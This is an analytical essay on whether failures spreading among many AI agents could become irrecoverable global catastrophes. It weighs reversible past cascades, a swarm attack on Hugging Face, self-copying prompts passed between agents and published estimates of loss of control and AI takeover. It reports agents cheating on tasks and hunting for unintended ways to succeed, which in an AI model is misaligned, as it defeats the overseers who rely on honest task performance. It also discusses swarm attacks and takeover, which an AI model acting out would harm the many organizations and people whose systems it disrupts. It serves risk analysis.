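Most of the cascades researchers have studied closely were reversible. The flash crash largely reversed within minutes, and the AWS outage ended within a day. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that the recent AI incidents did no significant damage. The organization still thinks loss of control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

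These recoveries depended on something outside the failing loop, such as new buyers or engineers who could make repairs by hand. Recovery can take decades when the failure destroys what would have driven it. Newfoundland's cod fishery, for example, closed in 1992 and reopened commercially only in 2024, on a small scale.

Engineers also know how to damp many cascades, and some of the remedies are easy to apply. Exponential backoff helped end congestion collapse on the early internet, and a sandbox completely stopped a self-copying prompt. This is a good reason to expect fewer disasters where one organization can install the remedy. It is less reassuring for military systems or competing companies, because any that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

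Well-aligned agents might repair failures themselves. Kosoy suggested that AI systems that reliably serve their owners could design better ways to cooperate. Critch's critics also expected honest AI advisers to warn governments of an approaching catastrophe, which would give the leading powers a strong reason to agree on limits. Small experiments offer some support, since some agents have persuaded infected peers to remove a self-copying prompt. But the agents at DeepMind that objected to cheating had no power to stop it, and Anthropic found that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another's work. Agents repairing a failing payment system would depend on one another in this way.

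Misalignment in single agents may explain most of the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July before OpenAI disclosed the size of the swarm, treated the attack as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in unintended ways. The swarm's size does not refute this, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Anthropic has found that swarms discover about as many software flaws as separate agents given the same computation. Anderson replies that coordination matters more in a real attack, where many agents acting at once leave defenders less time.

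Some of the alarm may be exaggerated. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport attributes the explosive reaction to commentators "long primed by Rationalist narratives" about AI escaping human control. That may explain why the story spread so fast, but it does not make the attack less serious.

### What would make a cascade irrecoverable

A local failure becomes a lasting global one only if it reaches many sectors, spreads faster than people can respond, leaves them without an independent fallback, and does damage they cannot repair.

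| Condition | Observed so far | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Reach across sectors | Yes, for hours | The AWS outage of October 2025 |
| Speed beyond human response | Yes | Share-price crashes lasting less than a second |
| No independent fallback | Partly | AWS's spare programs, which helped cause the outage |
| Lasting damage | Not on a large scale from AI agents | Data copied from Hugging Face |

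A failure at one cloud provider can already disrupt many organizations at once. Woods (2025) points out that the AWS outage cut off critical services for many "unrelated" organizations, and that outages at Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare followed within about a month. However, customers that had working systems elsewhere could still use them.

Independent fallbacks could become rarer if organizations stop employing people who can do the work without AI. A second AI system may have the same faults as the first, and the Gradient Institute warns that shared failures can look like agreement. People might then realize they need a fallback only after the damage is done.

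The biggest difference between past cascades and a catastrophe is how much lasting damage they do. A company can replace stolen passwords, though it cannot take back data that someone has copied. Deaths, a major war or the destruction of equipment that takes years to rebuild would be far worse. Agents that control weapons, laboratories or power grids are more likely to cause such harm than agents that trade shares.

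It is tempting to multiply the odds of the four conditions. If each held in one cascade in ten, independently of the others, all four would coincide in one cascade in 10,000. But a service that reaches many sectors often has few alternatives, and a fast failure leaves less time to prevent permanent harm. If one cascade in ten had wide reach, and each further condition then had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the figure would be

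0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25%,

or 125 times as high. Seeing three conditions in separate incidents therefore says little about how often all four would occur together.

### Why the contribution is hard to isolate

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gives one of the few estimates that come close to separating these dangers. He puts the chance that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first AI systems roughly as capable as people across most tasks (artificial general intelligence) at 35%. He gives a further 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. By his figures, if humanity survived the first danger, its chance of extinction would still be 50/65, or about 77%.

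The 50% includes deliberate human choices as well as the effects of interaction, however, because Critch expects some people to accept or even welcome the replacement of humanity. Some harm done through interaction may also belong to the 35%, since Critch explained in a later comment that he counts any extinction caused by a loss-of-control event under loss of control. In 2021 he had put the chance of extinction through a race to the bottom between countries or cultures at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. The categories differ somewhat, but the large change shows how much these figures depend on personal judgment.

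Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, judged it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. Her estimate describes how far the agents' behavior had gone, not the probability of a takeover, and it does not separate the swarm's contribution from that of the agents' own misalignment.

Better data would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the causes can multiply each other. Suppose the chance of catastrophe depended on alignment and contact between agents as follows:

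| | Agents kept apart | Agents in contact |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned agents | 0% | 1% |
| Misaligned agents | 2% | 10% |

In an example where misaligned agents are in contact and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, keeping the agents apart would remove 8 percentage points of risk and aligning them would remove 9. These add up to 17 because either measure prevents the harm that needs both causes, so that harm is counted twice. The Shapley value averages each cause's effect over the possible orders in which the causes are added, which gives 4.5 points to contact and 5.5 to misalignment. Those figures add up to 10, but a government cannot use them to predict what a particular safeguard would achieve, because keeping agents apart removes 8 points if alignment fails and only 1 if it succeeds.
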